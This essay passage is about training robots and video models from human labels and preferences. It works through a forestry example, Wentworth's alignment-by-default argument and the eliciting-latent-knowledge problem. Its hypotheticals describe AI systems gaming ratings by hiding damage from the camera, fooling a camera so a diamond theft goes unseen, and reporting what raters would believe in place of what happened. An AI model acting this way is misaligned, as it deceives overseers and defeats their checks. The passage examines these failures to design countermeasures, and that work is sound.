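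He is optimistic partly because language models learn from text, early in training, what people mean by "helpful" and "honest", which makes it more likely that these concepts will guide their behavior. A system trained on video alone starts without them. Its builders would have to use the same method to teach it which actions to reject as they use to teach it comfort, and "never deceive the patient" is at least as hard to show in a picture as "the patient is comfortable".

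## Teaching the system by feedback

A system trained on video and sensory data starts without words like "damage" or "deceive", but people can show it examples and indicate which ones they approve of. How much work this takes depends on what the system has already learned.

Suppose a forestry company wants its robot to fell trees without wounding the ones next to them. Supervisors watch clips of past fellings and mark each one "clean" or "damaged". If the robot's network already distinguishes clips in 1,024 ways, and one of these is whether a neighbouring tree has torn bark, it needs the labels only to identify that distinction. A wrong distinction agrees with a label about half the time, so each label rules out roughly half of the wrong ones remaining. After seventeen labels, there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong one is left.

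If the network makes no such distinction, the probe has to learn it from the labels. A probe on a representation of 1,000 numbers can fit any labels on 1,001 clips, even random ones, unless the clips line up in a special way. A perfect fit to 500 labels is therefore no evidence that the probe has found torn bark, unless something else in training favours the right answer.

### What disagreement costs

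Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how the cost rises when teacher and learner group things differently. In their model, a teacher describes a new object only by comparisons, such as "more like the oak than the pine", and the student interprets these using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of comparisons, the number of labels the student needs is proportional to

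1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Labels needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

When more than 50% of the answers are reversed, learning becomes easier again, because a student who knows this can switch them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at intermediate levels of agreement.

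Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether image networks learn better when they judge similarity as people do. They compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, and gave each network between 1 and 80 labelled pictures per category. The networks that agreed most with people learned best, but those in the middle did worse than those that agreed least. Agreement explained about 20% of the variation in learning from a single picture per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged. A company should therefore measure agreement on the kinds of scenes its own system will handle.

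The good results at low agreement are doubtful support for the theory, because its explanation requires a network to disagree with people on more than half of all comparisons. That seems unlikely after training on labelled photographs of everyday things. One family of networks, BEiT, combined very low agreement with good learning from few examples. Perhaps these networks have useful groupings that are unlike ours.

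Later work gives better evidence that agreement with human judgements helps a network learn, because it changed agreement within a network instead of comparing different networks. After Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected networks using human judgements, most of the networks learned new categories better from one picture per category.

### Preference feedback for robots

Robot researchers usually collect preferences, since it is easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a score. In the standard method, a network learns a reward r for each moment, and training fits it to people's choices with

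P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R is the sum of r over a clip. The robot then learns to act so as to raise the reward.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 5 preference labels to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer. They ran the labelled clips and thousands of unlabelled ones through a video network already trained on clips of everyday human activities, then gave each unlabelled pair the preference of the labelled pairs it most resembled. The arm succeeded in 80% of attempts with the banana and 70% with the drawer, compared with 50% for both when it learned from the labels alone. With ten attempts per task, those differences could be due to chance. The simulations are stronger evidence. On four handling tasks with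 10 labels each, average success was 67.6% with the video network and 31.0% without it.

Luu and colleagues point out that the video network's biases can pass into the reward. If the network puts all sunny clips close together, a preference for one sunny clip spreads to the others.

Some preferences depend on distinctions that existing networks don't make prominent. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) simulated a user who wants a robot to push objects to a goal together, not one at a time. Rewards based on three ready-made image networks had almost no correlation with this user's reward (between −0.1 and 0.03). The researchers then used all the feedback to adjust what a network treats as similar, and used closeness to a preferred video as the reward. With 150 rankings, the correlation rose to 0.59 and the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, compared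 with about 45% with 25 rankings. When they learned a reward directly from the same 150 rankings, the robot succeeded at most about 10% of the time, and the learned reward depended heavily on the robot's arm and the background.

They also taught real robots with 20 human rankings per task. In one task, the user wanted the robot to pick up a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing the crisps. The method needed a fifth of the usual feedback, which matters because 200 rankings for one task took about a day to collect.

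The contrast between selecting and building is starkest in *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which used preferences to teach world models how things move. Building a model of a simple puzzle or maze from scratch took about a million labels to reach roughly the accuracy that 1,000 recorded moves would give. Maze models that already predicted 84 to 88% of moves correctly reached 94 to 97% with 1,600 labels when the researchers asked mostly about moves the models were uncertain about. A program with access to the right answers supplied the labels, so human raters would probably have to give more.

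### Preference feedback for video generators

Evaluators for video generators usually learn from far more labels. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) used 79,797 pairs of videos for training. *Reward Lightning* (2026) used 64,390, which five professional annotators rated for motion, visual quality and fit to the prompt. People's preferences in videos depend on many distinctions, so an evaluator has to learn from the labels how much each one counts.

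A generator may already represent many of these distinctions. In *Through the PRISM*, Wu, Po and colleagues (2026) froze a video generator and trained only a small added network to predict people's preferences from the generator's internal activity. With ties excluded, the network predicted people's choices between finished videos 74% of the time on one test, while two evaluators built on vision-language models scored 72% and 77%. A larger generator gave better predictions than smaller ones. These generators, too, learned from captioned video.

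### What the rater could see

The forestry supervisors watch clips recorded by a camera on the robot's mast. Suppose that in 1% of fellings the falling tree tears the bark of a neighbouring tree on the side facing away from the camera. The supervisors mean "no neighbouring tree is wounded", but their labels fit "no neighbouring tree looks wounded from the mast" at least as well.

The chance that n labels include no hidden wound is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 labels and 0.7% for 500. With 100 labels, there is a fair chance that the data won't separate the two readings, and the network will learn whichever is easier to learn. With 500 labels, there will be five hidden wounds on average, and the supervisors will mark all five "clean", which is evidence for the wrong reading. More labels of the same kind will add to that evidence, and closer attention won't help the supervisors because the wounds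 aren't in the pictures. A robot that learned to earn "clean" ratings could also earn them by felling trees so that the wounds face away from the mast.

The wording of the question can cause a similar problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three but passes through a wall. People asked which route is better at the task may choose the short one, which rewards the model's mistake, while people asked which is more realistic will choose the long one.

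A system can also learn something unintended from people's choices between generated videos, because videos from different generators differ in sharpness, motion and content all at once. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, found that on one public test, the names of the two generators alone predicted 74.1% of people's choices. They then made pairs that differ in a single property. In one set, they paired each video with a copy that had been cut into six pieces and shuffled. People always picked the original, but the best of nine automated evaluators did so only 60.8% of the time, and six did no better than chance. Several of these evaluators were right more than 85% of the time when one video came from a weaker generator. Apparently they had learned what good generators' pictures look like but very little about the order of events.

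*VA-Judger* (2026), an evaluator for video with sound, addresses the same risk. It learned from about 10,000 human-labelled pairs, many of them hard to judge, because easy pairs alone could teach it to rely on superficial marks of particular generators.

Robot evaluators have trouble with hidden evidence too. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures. Most changes in the videos were progress, and a program that always answered "progress" beat half of the specialised single-camera evaluators on a score that weighs progress and setbacks equally. General-purpose vision-language models detected dropped objects much more often than objects placed neatly in the wrong spot, which look like progress. Nearly every evaluator scored lower when the camera missed the decisive part of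 the scene, and none of the 27 could report uncertainty.

The best evaluators were still useful for choosing among finished attempts, picking the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time. Training a robot to raise the score is riskier because it adds optimisation pressure. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

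### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth described a way that imperfect labels could work. If a network already has a simple representation of what people mean, it can easily predict the labels by using that representation. The labels have to be good enough for the network to identify that concept, but not good enough for it to learn the process that produced them. He warned that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

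In the forestry example, suppose the network starts out favouring "wounded" over "looks wounded from the mast" by 1,000 to 1, because real wounds help it predict other things, such as which trees later die. Suppose also that supervisors press the wrong button 5% of the time. A hidden wound then has a 5% chance of being marked "clean" if "wounded" is the right reading, and a 95% chance if "looks wounded from the mast" is. Each such label shifts the odds towards the wrong reading by a factor of 19, so three of them (19³ = 6,859) outweigh the initial 1,000 to 1. If 1% of labels are of this kind, that takes about 300 labels.

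The lower end of the window depends on how much information the labels carry. Picking one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, and with slips in 5% of labels, each label carries at most 0.71 bits. The supervisors need at least 14 labels, so the window runs from about 14 to 300. With slips in 30% of labels, it runs from about 84 to 900. Wentworth hoped that very noisy data would hide the rating process. Noise delays the wrong reading, but in this example it raises the lower end of the window by a larger factor than the upper end. If a quarter of all fellings hid a wound, three hidden wounds would turn up within about 12 labels and there would be no window.

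These numbers are invented, but they fit Wentworth's expectation that most training objectives are bad enough that a little data would reveal the difference. He gave this route only a 10 to 20% chance of working for human values, even if the system represents them simply. He thought it would most likely fail because people would try one objective after another and keep the systems that seem to work, which favours systems that only look right. The odds should be better for torn bark than for human values, because somebody can walk round the tree and check.

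### Reporting what the system knows or what a person would say

The same problem arises when people ask a system questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan that looks good. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent the trick somewhere, so asking it whether the diamond is still there would help.

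The obvious method is to train an added network, the reporter, on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters fit those cases:

- The direct translator computes its answer from the system's representation of what happened.
- The human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

A translator, which answers from the system's own model of the world, and a simulator, which predicts what people would answer, agree whenever people are right. If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better. After training, if a diamond is stolen without people noticing, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

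Christiano and colleagues went through a series of remedies and found a possible failure for each. For example, the person who staged a trick could supply the answer instead of someone who only watched the video. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the most careful viewer possible, who would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. Another remedy penalises complicated reporters, because a reporter that imitates people has to contain a whole model of how they think. But that model has a fixed size, while a reporter that translates the system's concepts into ours gets more complicated the further those concepts are from ours. If the system's concepts are very strange, imitating the rater could be simpler than translating. This could make the problem worse for a system trained on perception, especially for concepts such as consent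 that cameras barely record.

A language model has read an enormous number of human opinions, so it already has much of what it needs to simulate people's answers. V-JEPA 2 never had to predict what anyone would say, and would have to learn that from the labels. But reporting what a picture shows requires no model of people, and a video system learns a great deal about pictures. Its likelier mistake is probably to report appearances rather than what people believe.

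Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want something that works no matter how capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples show that fitting the labels can't rule out learning the simulator, but not that an ordinary robot would learn it.

### A procedure

The forestry company can do a good deal to make its labels mean what the supervisors intend.

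1. List the rival readings before anyone labels a clip. "Clean" might also match fellings in good light, slow falls or widely spaced trees.
2. Create cases in which the readings differ. Collecting 30 hidden wounds by chance would take about 3,000 clips, but foresters can stage them. They can fell a tree against a neighbour's far side, and smear mud on the near side of an unharmed trunk. The person who inspected the tree should write the label, not the person who watched the clip.
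3. Check that the system's inputs contain some trace of the answer, such as the sound of scraping or the way the trunk shook. If they don't, add a camera. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, a poor main view plus two other cameras beat a good single view for all five evaluators that could take several views separately.
4. Compare scenes that are nearly identical, with the wound visible in one and hidden in the other. Christiano and colleagues suggest this kind of check, because a reporter that mentions the damage only when a person could see it is probably simulating the person.
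5. Test on new settings that played no part in training, such as another forest, another season or a lower camera. If the system makes no mistakes on 300 clips, its error rate there is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. Rare hidden wounds need a test set of their own, because 300 ordinary clips would contain only about three.
6. Ask for explanations. Engineers can connect a language model to the frozen video network and ask it whether a neighbouring tree was wounded and what in the clip indicates this. "Can't tell" must be an allowed answer, and some of the training clips should require it.

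The language interface can lose what captions seldom mention, and it may replace a distinction that has no name with the nearest word. The language model can also easily act as a human simulator, because it brings expectations from its training text. If that text describes careful foresters leaving the bark intact, the model may report intact bark whatever the video network represents. The engineers can test for this by giving it the representation of a different clip and asking the same question. If the explanation hardly changes, it didn't come from the clip. Even if the interface never mentions torn bark, the video network may represent it, so the engineers should also train a probe for it.
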